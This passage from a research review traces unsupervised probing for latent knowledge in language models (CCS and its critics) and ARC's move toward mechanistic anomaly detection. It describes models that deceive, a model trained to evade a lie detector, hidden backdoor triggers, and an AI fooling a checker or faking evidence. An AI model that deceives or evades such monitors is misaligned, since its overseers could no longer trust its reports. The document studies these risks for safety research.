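The final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. With the values 0.9 and 0.2 the average is 0.85, so the probe's answer is that cats are mammals. A probe that gives 0.2 and 0.9 has the same loss but the opposite answer, so the loss is no help in distinguishing a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better score. In an appendix they describe a way to make this choice without labels, but they did not use it in their evaluations.

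### What the gain of four points measures

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot answers, meaning whichever answer the model assigns a higher probability when given no worked examples. They adjusted these so that each model's two answers came up equally often, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS scored 71.2%, 4 percentage points higher. The averages cover ten datasets and five models, and exclude a sixth model, T0, which had already been trained on nine of the datasets.

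The gain was 12.7 points for T5, 5.7 for GPT-J, about 2 for two others, and slightly negative for RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would have been just under 2 points. An ordinary probe trained with labels scored 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' adjusted answers and that ceiling.

The consistency term may not explain even this gain. Burns and colleagues also tried subtracting one activation in each pair from the other and splitting the results along the direction in which they varied most. This method ignores consistency but scored 70.1%. Most of the success therefore seems to come from writing each question out twice, as Scott Emmons argued from these numbers in 2023.

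When CCS is more accurate than the model's own answers, that is only indirect evidence of hidden knowledge. A more direct test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to induce another wrong answer. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This would suggest hidden knowledge if the wrong answers had caused the drop, but Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved much the same when the preceding answers were correct. The unfamiliar format may have caused it instead, in which case the test shows that CCS withstands odd prompts, which is useful but has less to do with honesty.

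### What the paper and the forum post claimed

Burns and colleagues begin their abstract with a problem close to the one ARC posed. Models that learn to write text people rate highly may make errors that people cannot detect. The paper proposes to get around this by reading knowledge from the model's activations, but it tests the method only on questions with known answers that people could check, such as whether a film review is positive or which ending suits a story.

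They do distinguish their work from ARC's. They write that both concern knowledge people cannot evaluate, but that ARC treats this as a theoretical worst-case problem while they treat it as an empirical one. That is a clear disclaimer about the standard of success, but they give no similar warning about the missing hard questions. In their limitations section, they instead say that the method needs a model that actively works out whether a text is true, and that they had not tried it on models that lie.

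In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), a forum post for alignment researchers, Burns was much more explicit about what the paper did not show. According to the post, it did not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, recover superhuman knowledge, or catch a model that is actively deceiving people. Burns guessed that current models represent only something like what a human would say is true. If so, CCS had found something closer to ARC's human simulator than to its direct translator.

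The post also explains why Burns was still optimistic. A very capable model might represent only a few truth-like features, such as its own belief and the human opinion. Researchers could find them all with a method like CCS, then use a little more information to pick the right one. On questions too hard for people, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should give a confident answer. Burns credits this idea to Beth Barnes. It would help where people know they are unsure. In the SmartVault, though, people who watch a perfect fake are confident and wrong, so both features would give equally confident answers.

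In the comments, a researcher who was also working on ELK agreed with much of the post and thought its central hope was probably right, that truth would remain simple to read from a model for some time past human level. The commenter called testing this a key priority, but was not surprised that CCS could match a model's own answers, because a model should clearly represent what it is about to output. The commenter considered only the margin by which CCS beat those answers informative. Burns replied that the surprising part was finding such a feature without labels.

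Readers of the two texts thus got rather different impressions. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and its listing there includes "honesty" and "truthfulness" as keywords. Someone who found it there would have had little reason to look for the list of caveats on a forum.

### Random probes and twenty directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) thought readers had got "a bit carried away" with the results. Roger, who later led the work on measurement tampering, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

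A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS was not simply relying on quirks of individual datasets.

However, probes with random weights and no training averaged 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because the rule keeps the better of two readings, so a random probe that is right 25% of the time becomes one that is right 75% of the time when its answers are reversed. But under the same rule, coin tosses on 400 questions would average only about 52%. The random probes must therefore have picked up something related to truth, which suggests that this information is easy to find on such datasets. Roger recommended random probes as the baseline for future work. Burns accepted this in the comments, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

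Roger then trained a series of probes, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, to test whether CCS finds one special direction. Twenty such probes had similar accuracy on most datasets. Roger concluded that many truth-like features exist and that it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs.

Burns disagreed about what this meant. If activations for true texts lie near the point (1, 1) and those for false texts near (−1, −1), a probe that reads only the first coordinate will separate them, and so will one that reads only the second. The two directions are perpendicular, but the probes always give the same answers. Twenty probes that are accurate on easy questions may therefore all be separating texts in the same way. This reply is convincing for easy questions, but it leaves open what the probes would do on hard ones, where truth and human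 opinion differ, because neither Burns nor Roger had tested any.

Roger also measured the loss on questions outside the training set. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.2, and CCS sometimes did worse than that. It often rated both the "Yes" and the "No" text as true, or both as false, and still reached the right answer because it gave the correct one a higher probability. So a probe could be accurate without the consistency that was supposed to show it was detecting truth. Roger called the paper's opening figure misleading because it showed consistent predictions without labeling them as training data. Burns agreed that the label was missing and promised to add it.

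### Features that are not knowledge

The same year, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), tested both CCS and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method of training probes with labels. With the labelled method, probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b classified statements of scientific fact correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word seems to have had only a partial effect on these probes.

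Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in the training data. They thought CCS faced a similar problem in principle, since many things besides truth are consistent under negation. If most people believe a statement, for example, most also believe that its negation is false.

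Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger version of this claim in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their proof applies to any property that a question either has or lacks, such as having an even number of letters. If *h* is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it does not, then a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a consistency term of [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and in this example it answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

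Farquhar and colleagues also proved that one can change any probe's answers at will without changing the loss, by replacing each of its two probabilities with one minus itself wherever its answer differs from the desired one. The result applies to a symmetrical version of the loss, which they introduced because the original favours low probabilities for no good reason.

These proofs show that bad probes with a low loss exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can detect only what a model represents fairly simply, and a model gains little from tracking how many letters a question has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find knowledge, so whatever makes CCS work must come from somewhere else, such as the prompt or the model. Experiments are needed to show whether CCS fails in practice.

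One experiment with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the original prompts, CCS and two simpler methods without labels classified the reviews well. With the extra words, all three fell to 50% accuracy, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly instead. An ordinary probe trained with labels still worked, so the information about the reviews was still there.

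No real dataset ends in random nouns, so the researchers next added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt describes her as an expert whom everybody copies, then gives her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review is positive or negative. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt had Alice repeat her opinion several times.

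In a subtler prompt, Alice sorts short texts by topic and always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gives her opinion of the text being classified. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted what Alice would say. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. With this prompt, the two simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

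The experiments with Alice come closest of all the CCS experiments to ARC's concern, because a human simulator also reports somebody's opinion. But it is uncertain what the probes learned, since Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could predict Alice's stated opinion just by detecting whether the word she used matches the word at the end of the prompt. The subtler version has no such word to match, but the effect was weaker.

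Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording affected how well CCS worked. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, it did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. A method that reads what a model knows should not need such an instruction, and an overseer without labels could not tell which wording worked best.

Farquhar and colleagues also rejected Burns's plan to list the few truth-like features and choose among them. They expected language models to represent many points of view, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps to predict internet text. In *Discussion* (2023), a companion forum post, they were over 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies. They were 70% confident that the same was true of the wider class of methods that search for consistency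 without labels.

### Replies and results up to 2026

Some later researchers have defended parts of the programme. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes caused the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported. It suggests that the language model matters more, and tests this by training probes on affirmative statements and applying them to negations in models of different strength. If this is right, poor results on one model from 2023 do not rule out the approach. However, the paper counts a probe as generalising if it does better than chance, which is a very low bar for anyone who wants to rely on it.

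Others tried to fix CCS. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reported that how well CCS worked varied widely between runs, datasets and models, and developed an alternative based on one of the simpler methods in the original paper. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent feature may not be the one researchers want.

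Burns later worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which presents a way to train models without human labels. The method matched training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. They describe their aim as eliciting *skills*, which is easier to demonstrate than eliciting knowledge. If a model gets better at marking mathematics, the researchers have elicited the skill, regardless of what the model believes.

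The most thorough recent test is *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Fabien Roger (2026). They tried CCS and several other methods on school mathematics problems with added irrelevant features, such as a change of tense. More prominent features caused more errors. On political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even though the prompt clearly specified something else.

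They also mixed the mathematics problems with political questions that have no factual answer, on which a good method should be unsure. Many methods were at least as confident about politics as about mathematics, and one classified all the liberal answers as correct. Combining several probes or adding some labelled easy questions sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. People need these methods most where they have no answers to check the results against, and good scores on standard benchmarks would probably make them too optimistic.

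Labels do not remove the difficulty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) examined eight existing probes on models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. It used 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models. Many of the probes failed, especially at comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' worry about simulated beliefs.

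Later evidence has mostly counted against CCS as a way to find knowledge. There is more support for the narrower finding that a probe can sort true answers from false ones without labels when truth is the most prominent difference.

### Overclaims, ambiguous wording and disclaimers

A single paper can't show whether overclaiming is common. Seven of the eight works in the earlier table of conditions have "latent knowledge" in the title or describe their problem in terms of ELK. The exception is the study of secret knowledge by Cywiński and colleagues, which uses its own term. These seven matter most to the history of the term "eliciting latent knowledge," but they are not a random sample, and most of their authors know alignment research well.

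Here, an explicit overclaim is a claim, made without a supporting test, that a method meets ARC's worst-case standard or works on knowledge people cannot check. A clear disclaimer identifies a part of ARC's problem that the paper leaves out. The wording is ambiguous if a claim holds under the paper's own definition of ELK but a reader using ARC's definition would take it to mean more.

| Work | How the authors relate it to ARC's problem | Wording |
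|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (2022) | They call ARC's problem worst-case and their own empirical | Clear disclaimer |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) | They leave models that go wrong only where nobody can check to later work | Clear disclaimer |
| Measurement tampering (2023) | They aim at "average-case narrow ELK" | Clear disclaimer |
| *Towards eliciting latent knowledge* (2025) | They cite ARC as motivation and test words that people can recognise | Ambiguous |
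| Park and colleagues (2026) | They define latent knowledge using a correct answer they already have | Ambiguous |
| Friedl and colleagues (2026) | They list shared concepts between AI and people as a limitation | Clear disclaimer |
| Finke and colleagues (2026) | They define ELK as extracting information from a misaligned model | Ambiguous |

No paper explicitly overclaimed, three used ambiguous wording and four included clear disclaimers. A stricter judge could count *MechELK*, by Park and colleagues, as an overclaim, because its procedure needs the correct answer and so cannot elicit it in ARC's sense. But they do not mention ARC's report, so they can hardly have claimed progress on the problem it describes.

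A disclaimer may also cover only part of the gap. Burns and colleagues' disclaimer covers the worst case but not the human simulator, which Burns discussed only in the forum post. It also comes late in the paper, long after the abstract mentions errors that people cannot detect.

Theoretical work has this problem too. Friedl and colleagues called their paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, but their proof covers only training on behaviour. Someone who knows only the title could conclude that no method can work, which would be as wrong as concluding that CCS had solved the problem.

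A paper could also overclaim about something other than ELK, and the main dispute over CCS is of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues say that they refute its key claims, namely that knowledge has a special structure and that CCS uses it. They don't accuse anyone of misrepresenting ARC's problem. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, who assessed the paper and Burns's post together in January 2024, came closest to a charge of overclaiming. The review praises the work for showing that simple experiments could make headway, but calls the results "somewhat overstated" and the paper "somewhat misleading in its presentation". Its main complaints are that the paper gives the consistency term too much credit and barely mentions that test labels were used to decide which way to read each probe.

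By 2026, papers on lie detection were stating their limits more prominently. Cooney and colleagues did so in their abstract. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports successfully training a model to evade its method, and recommends using the method only alongside other checks. The criticism of CCS may have encouraged this caution, though it could equally reflect the poor results.

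### How other people described CCS

Even when a paper states its claims carefully, others may overstate them when summarising it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* is a mild example. Its background section says, with no qualification, that CCS "extracts the latent knowledge within large language models", then explains a few lines later that CCS may find some other feature instead. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would have learned something that the paper's authors did not believe to be generally true.

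A page of notes with the same title as *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, written the week the paper appeared, opens with the question of how to tell whether a language model's statements are true when human evaluators can't easily tell. Its answer is that one can identify true and false text from unlabelled activations. Each sentence is defensible alone, but together they suggest an experiment on questions that human evaluators found hard, and there was no such experiment. The answer is in the first person plural, so the wording may well come from the authors' own announcement.

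Another kind of overstatement treats a gain in accuracy as evidence of dishonesty. Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, and *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that this led some researchers to conclude that language models "lie". In a talk of the same name, a co-author gave the example of a model that is 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate. That gap alone does not show that the model secretly knows the answer to another 5% of the questions.

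If a probe answers 5 more questions correctly than the model does, it does not follow that the model knew the truth on five questions and said something else. Out of 100 questions, the probe might correct 15 of the model's mistakes and make 10 new ones. Its lead of 5 would be the difference between those two counts and would not correspond to any particular five questions. The probe may simply be slightly better at guessing.

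Critics of CCS also linked it to ELK. In a forum summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann describe lie detection as especially relevant to ELK. They were right that it is relevant, but when a method's successes and failures are both discussed as work on ELK, readers can easily forget that neither involved questions people could not check.

These examples show that overstatement happened, but not how common it was. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that many people had dramatically overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done. The same person thought the ideas in the forum post were good, but believed they had received far more attention than they would have without the misunderstanding. The reviewer agreed that people had overrated the results, but no more than they had overrated other work that became popular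 in the community. If the participant is right, the exaggeration helped to spread a useful research question but also misled people about how close anyone was to answering it.

### One name for two problems

Readers can draw a false conclusion from true statements. Suppose someone learns from ARC that a solution to ELK would let the owners of a vault find out whether their diamond is still there, then reads that a new method elicits latent knowledge from language models with 90% accuracy. They might wrongly conclude that the method could detect nine out of ten missing diamonds. ARC's example involves knowledge the owners cannot check, while the 90% figure may be for identifying whether film reviews are positive.

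Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described this problem in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, before ELK had a name. They call it overloading, which means taking a term with a precise technical meaning and using it loosely or for something else. For example, "deconvolution" originally meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution. Deep learning researchers then began using the word for a different operation, so in later papers it could mean either.

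Such a change can also hide a lack of progress. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that "reading comprehension" once named a grand challenge for AI but had come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Because the name stayed the same, a high score on those datasets sounds like success at the grand challenge, even if no one lied or exaggerated.

Lipton and Steinhardt identify two related habits that fit this case. One is choosing a technical term whose everyday meaning suggests more than the evidence supports. "Knowledge", "truth" and "lie detector" are examples, and they caused more of the trouble with CCS than ARC's phrase did. The other is using what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have several meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that such a word can be useful as the name of an aspiration or an academic department, but say it causes confusion in a technical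 argument. By that test, EleutherAI's use of "ELK" to name a research programme is reasonable, but writing that a method "performs ELK" is risky.

In *Troubling Trends*, Lipton and Steinhardt admit to most of these habits themselves and expect to fall into them again. Steinhardt co-wrote the CCS paper four years later. Their admission is some reason not to treat the habits as signs of bad faith, and it also suggests that knowing about the problem is not enough to avoid it.

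The analogy with reading comprehension is limited, because ARC's report remained easy to find and Friedl and colleagues returned to its original problem in 2026. The loose meaning is now used alongside the strict one. Researchers are therefore less likely to forget the original problem entirely, but readers still have to work out which meaning a given paper uses.

### Whether a better label would help

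The simplest remedy is to add a qualifier to "ELK". Roger and colleagues called their target "average-case narrow ELK", so an informed reader can tell which standard they relaxed and which questions they covered. The 2024 reviewer similarly described CCS as a variant of "empirical, average-case" ELK.

People outside the field will not understand qualifiers, and people who cite a paper tend to drop them when they shorten its description. *Cluster-norm* acknowledges the weaknesses of CCS but still summarises it in a sentence with no qualifiers. A qualifier in the title would probably be repeated more often than one in the discussion of related work, since citations include titles.

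A new name such as "secret elicitation" would separate this work more clearly from ARC's problem, since few readers would mistake it for a solution to the SmartVault. But the meaning of a new name can loosen too. Wen and colleagues applied "unsupervised elicitation" to skills that they could measure. Canavan and colleagues then used it for methods meant to guide models on tasks beyond human supervision, and warned that results on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence about such tasks. The new term soon had the same gap between what people hope for and what they can test. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that replacing an established term also confuses readers. In this case, it would also separate the experiments from the theory that inspired many of them.

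Avoiding the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" would have made little difference in the case of CCS. The full phrase is not in the paper's title or abstract. Even if Burns and colleagues had never mentioned ARC, Farquhar and colleagues could have run the same experiments and raised the same objection, that the method finds whatever is most prominent and the paper calls it knowledge. A title such as "Classifying answers from activations without labels" would have avoided this objection but attracted fewer readers.

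Stating in the abstract what a paper did and did not test would help more than either remedy. The CCS abstract might have said, "All our questions have answers that people can check, and we did not test whether the method finds what the model believes or what a person would say." Burns wrote nearly this in the forum post, so adding it to the abstract would not have hurt the paper. Other people could still leave it out of their summaries, but readers of the paper would see it before the results.

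## Whether the worst-case problem lost attention

Looser work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could draw attention away from the strict, worst-case problem even if every paper described its results accurately. Researchers who might have tackled the worst case could instead choose a problem on which progress can be scored, and money and credit could follow them. If that happened, it should have affected the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the strict problem and kept working on it after the 2022 prize. ARC now spends little time on ELK itself, but its researchers mostly explain the change by how hard the problem turned out to be.

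### From honest answers to normal reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) discussed many ways to train an honest reporter in its 2021 report. Over the next year, it concentrated almost entirely on one idea from the report, examining why a model's predictions fit together as they do. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano explains how this would work in the vault example.

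The owners start with situations in which they are confident that nobody tampered with anything. In these situations, the predictor often forecasts that several cameras will show the same diamond from different angles, and that it will barely change from one moment to the next. Something about the predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must produce this very specific pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation, labeled π, might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

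Now the owners consider a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera. They check whether π accounts for this forecast too, instead of asking a reporter whether the diamond is there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so π no longer applies. π also doesn't apply if the robber hacks the cameras, because the picture no longer comes from light bouncing off the diamond. Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

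This version doesn't require training a reporter on human answers, so training cannot produce a human simulator by mistake. The owners depend instead on clean examples and a good explanation.

A real model will have many reasons for the same forecast. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the training examples for four reasons, which account for 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1% of cases. The owners believe that tampering explains less than 1% of cases, but they don't know which reason it is. They therefore consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases. Every such set includes the three common reasons, but it can leave out the fourth. If the diamond appears safe under a new plan only because of the fourth reason, at least one of these sets doesn't explain it, and the owners reject the plan.

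The fourth reason may be rare but harmless. A more serious false alarm arises if nobody tried to rob the vault during training. A clever defence that stops a robber is then also a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and the owners might reject it along with the tampering.

As a remedy, Christiano suggested the idea behind exclusion fine-tuning, that honest measurements agree because they share a cause. A camera and a pressure plate under the diamond agree for the same reason whether no robber comes or a defence succeeds, so a clever defence need not raise the alarm. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

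### What a formal explanation would add

All this needs a definition of "explanation". ARC wanted something weaker than a proof that a large network's weights make diamonds stay put, which it did not expect anyone to produce. It wanted something like the arguments that convince mathematicians before they have a proof. For example, mathematicians have long expected infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, because primes thin out at a known rate and otherwise seem to fall independently. Such an argument presumes that two things are independent until someone points out a connection, and it can turn out to be wrong.

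ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* set out the problem of making this kind of reasoning precise. In an interview about the paper (Filan, 2023), ARC's Mark Xu expressed the hope that a formal account would yield a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly".

With such a definition, a computer could find and apply explanations without anyone understanding them. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims to give people a partial understanding of the network.

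An explanation could also provide information about cases that nobody has tested. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Neyman estimates that finding this out would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but someone who knows the structure and tests each condition separately would need only about three million.

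ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from a model's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tests. Ordinary sampling would suggest that its average output is 1. Without other grounds for expecting outputs above zero, a mechanistic estimator counts only those hundred inputs, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs its estimate is 100/2ⁿ. It needs an explanation that covers the other inputs before it can give an estimate of 1.

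### What ARC now calls its goal

In late 2022, ARC still described all of this as work on ELK. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides its "current plan for solving ELK" into three steps: define explanations, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular explanation accounts for a given case. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months and considered the second the main risk.

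Two years later, Jacob Hilton's overview for ARC, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), still treated ELK as one of two central problems, along with keeping an AI system aligned on unfamiliar inputs. Hilton defined ELK as training a system to report its internal beliefs "rather than what it predicts a human would think", which preserves the contrast between the two reporters. ARC still made worst-case assumptions whenever a method's success depended on unknown facts about future systems.

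The emphasis changed in 2025, when ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling. Neyman motivates this with a simple safety scheme in which one AI checks another's outputs for catastrophes. But a clever model might fool the checker, and catastrophes may be too rare to find by sampling. The first problem resembles the one in the vault, and Neyman mostly leaves it out of scope to concentrate on the second.

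By 2026, ELK had largely disappeared from ARC's descriptions of its current work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by ARC's Mike Winer, lists five ingredients of the agenda and marks only anomaly detection as optional. Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it had mostly been set aside for now. The overview's main text does not mention ELK, but it does describe the difficulty of telling an AI that improves the world from one that makes its user think the world has improved. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

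Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), which announces his return as executive director, does not name ELK either. According to a footnote, ARC still believes that explanations could help define goals in terms of what causes people's observations, but it has not developed this idea recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not disowned the original problem. In June 2026 its homepage still referred readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda and method, and ARC still rejected any algorithm for which it could see a plausible way to fail. There is no sign that ARC adopted the looser meaning of ELK, or that it stopped using the name because other people had.

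### ARC's own easier problem

Like the experimental work on ELK, ARC's recent results concern an easier problem with a measurable answer. The general principle behind them is still ambitious. It holds that every network, however its weights came about, has an explanation of roughly the same size as the network that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. But the estimator only has to do well on average over randomly chosen questions, because if only one question mattered, the explanation could simply contain its answer.

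ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on the simplest case, a basic kind of network with random, untrained weights. The algorithm calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For a network with *n* units in each layer, the time needed to reach an error of about ε is proportional to *n*²/ε² for sampling and *n*/ε² for ARC's best algorithm. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

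ARC's algorithm was also better than sampling at estimating the probability of rare events. Drawing *N* samples is nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in *N*. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in *N* with an error below 30%.

These results do not yet apply to trained networks, where any latent knowledge would be. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. It has also started a public contest to improve the algorithms. ARC presents this work as progress on estimation and says how far it still is from useful networks, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a solution to ELK. So an organisation committed to the worst case also found it useful to work on an average-case problem, under a different name.

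### What ARC wanted from outside experiments

ARC's clearest statement about outside experiments predates most of the papers that use "eliciting latent knowledge" loosely. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano wrote that he was "very excited about empirical work", whether it led towards a worst-case solution or only to something that worked on realistic networks. He expected many groups to study such problems for reasons unrelated to ARC and thought alignment researchers should take an interest in their results.

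One suggested project was to detect a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Researchers can build backdoors into tiny models and easily tell whether a detector works. To make the task harder, they can require a defender to choose a detector before an attacker designs the backdoor. Christiano wrote that if defenders reliably won this game, researchers would learn a lot about whether anyone can tell a model's internal mechanisms apart.

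Other projects would use ordinary language models. A character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model lacks the right one, or because the model predicts that the character would not know it. These projects could test whether a detector trained only on the first kind of case can recognise the second.

Christiano also proposed toy versions of the vault. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid, watched by two cameras that report only colour. Placing a diamond-coloured rock in front of each camera and a rock of the right weight on a pressure plate would make a stolen diamond appear safe. He expected ELK to be fairly easy in this case, because there was little reason for training to favour a human simulator.

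ARC advised researchers to study anomaly detection instead of attacking ELK directly, because existing models posed hard anomaly detection problems but not hard ELK problems. Some researchers did so. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) credits Christiano with the idea of flagging unusual behaviour without understanding all of a model's reasoning. But ARC's advice also implies that someone who tests "ELK" on an existing model is probably testing an easy version.

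ARC has said little since then about papers that use the name for easier problems. Hilton's overview, Winer's overview and *Returning to ARC* neither approve of the practice nor complain about it. Their silence doesn't show that ARC approves, but all three discuss obstacles to ARC's work, and none mentions confusion over the name.

### Obstacles that former and current staff describe

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left doubting that its plan could work. The first post in his critical series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), focuses on finding explanations. ARC supported the project and recommended the series to its blog readers.

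Matolcsi worries mainly about facts that have no explanation inside a model. Given the word "Barack", a language model predicts "Obama" because the two words often occurred together in its training text. Researchers explaining the model have to accept this as a brute fact, since otherwise their explanation would have to include the history of American politics. But if they also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever they test it, they have explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts to accept without explanation.

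Explaining too much is also a danger. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. An automated search for good explanations might use up its resources rediscovering gravity and never explain whether the model is deceptive. At the time, ARC hoped to reward explanations for covering the most important behaviour first, but Matolcsi knew of no workable way to do this.

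Another objection involves explanations that refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because competent staff want to keep the shelves full. It would be just as natural to say that the diamond appears on camera because a competent AI wants it to. That explanation fits an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture equally well.

In 2025 someone at ARC replied that they read part of the criticism as saying the plan was extremely daunting and ambitious, and they largely agreed. They also argued that a formal theory of explanations that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. After further discussion, they accepted that any realistic use would have to deal with brute facts about the training data.

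A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in 2026, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. For example, a chess program's chances after losing its queen follow from the rules and the two players' programs, so ARC ought to be able to predict them more accurately than it could by playing many games. The words "Barack Obama" involve a simple fact about outside data, which ARC could accept as a given. But the claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without explanation.

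This shows where to draw the line more clearly than ARC could a year earlier, but it also commits ARC to explaining much more. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet do this even for the simplest networks. The researcher who replied to Matolcsi thought the bolder claims would help ARC find out sooner whether it was wrong.

On the objection about goals, the researcher agreed that an AI cannot be sure of the intentions of another AI it builds. ARC's plan is to align systems of the current kind, with no guarantee about the AIs those systems might build.

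Winer describes a difficulty from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could be just as hard to interpret, nobody could explain the finished network in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

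An outside commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that whether an AI is aligned depends on people, their intentions and the circumstances, so it cannot be determined from the model's computation. This objection is weaker against ELK, because the owners of the vault know what they mean by "the diamond is still there". But they would still need a way to refer to the diamond itself, not just its image on camera. Christiano acknowledged in the same discussion that this philosophical work remained to be done.

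All this supports a rival explanation for the decline in work on ELK, that people moved to other problems because this one was too hard. In late 2022 ARC expected rapid progress on checking whether a behaviour has its normal explanation. In 2026 Winer could not say how such a check would work, and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Christiano, who in 2021 had put the chance of a worst-case solution to ELK at perhaps 50%, now gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The two figures concern different goals, but neither is evidence that the work mainly lacked attention.

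### People, money and credit

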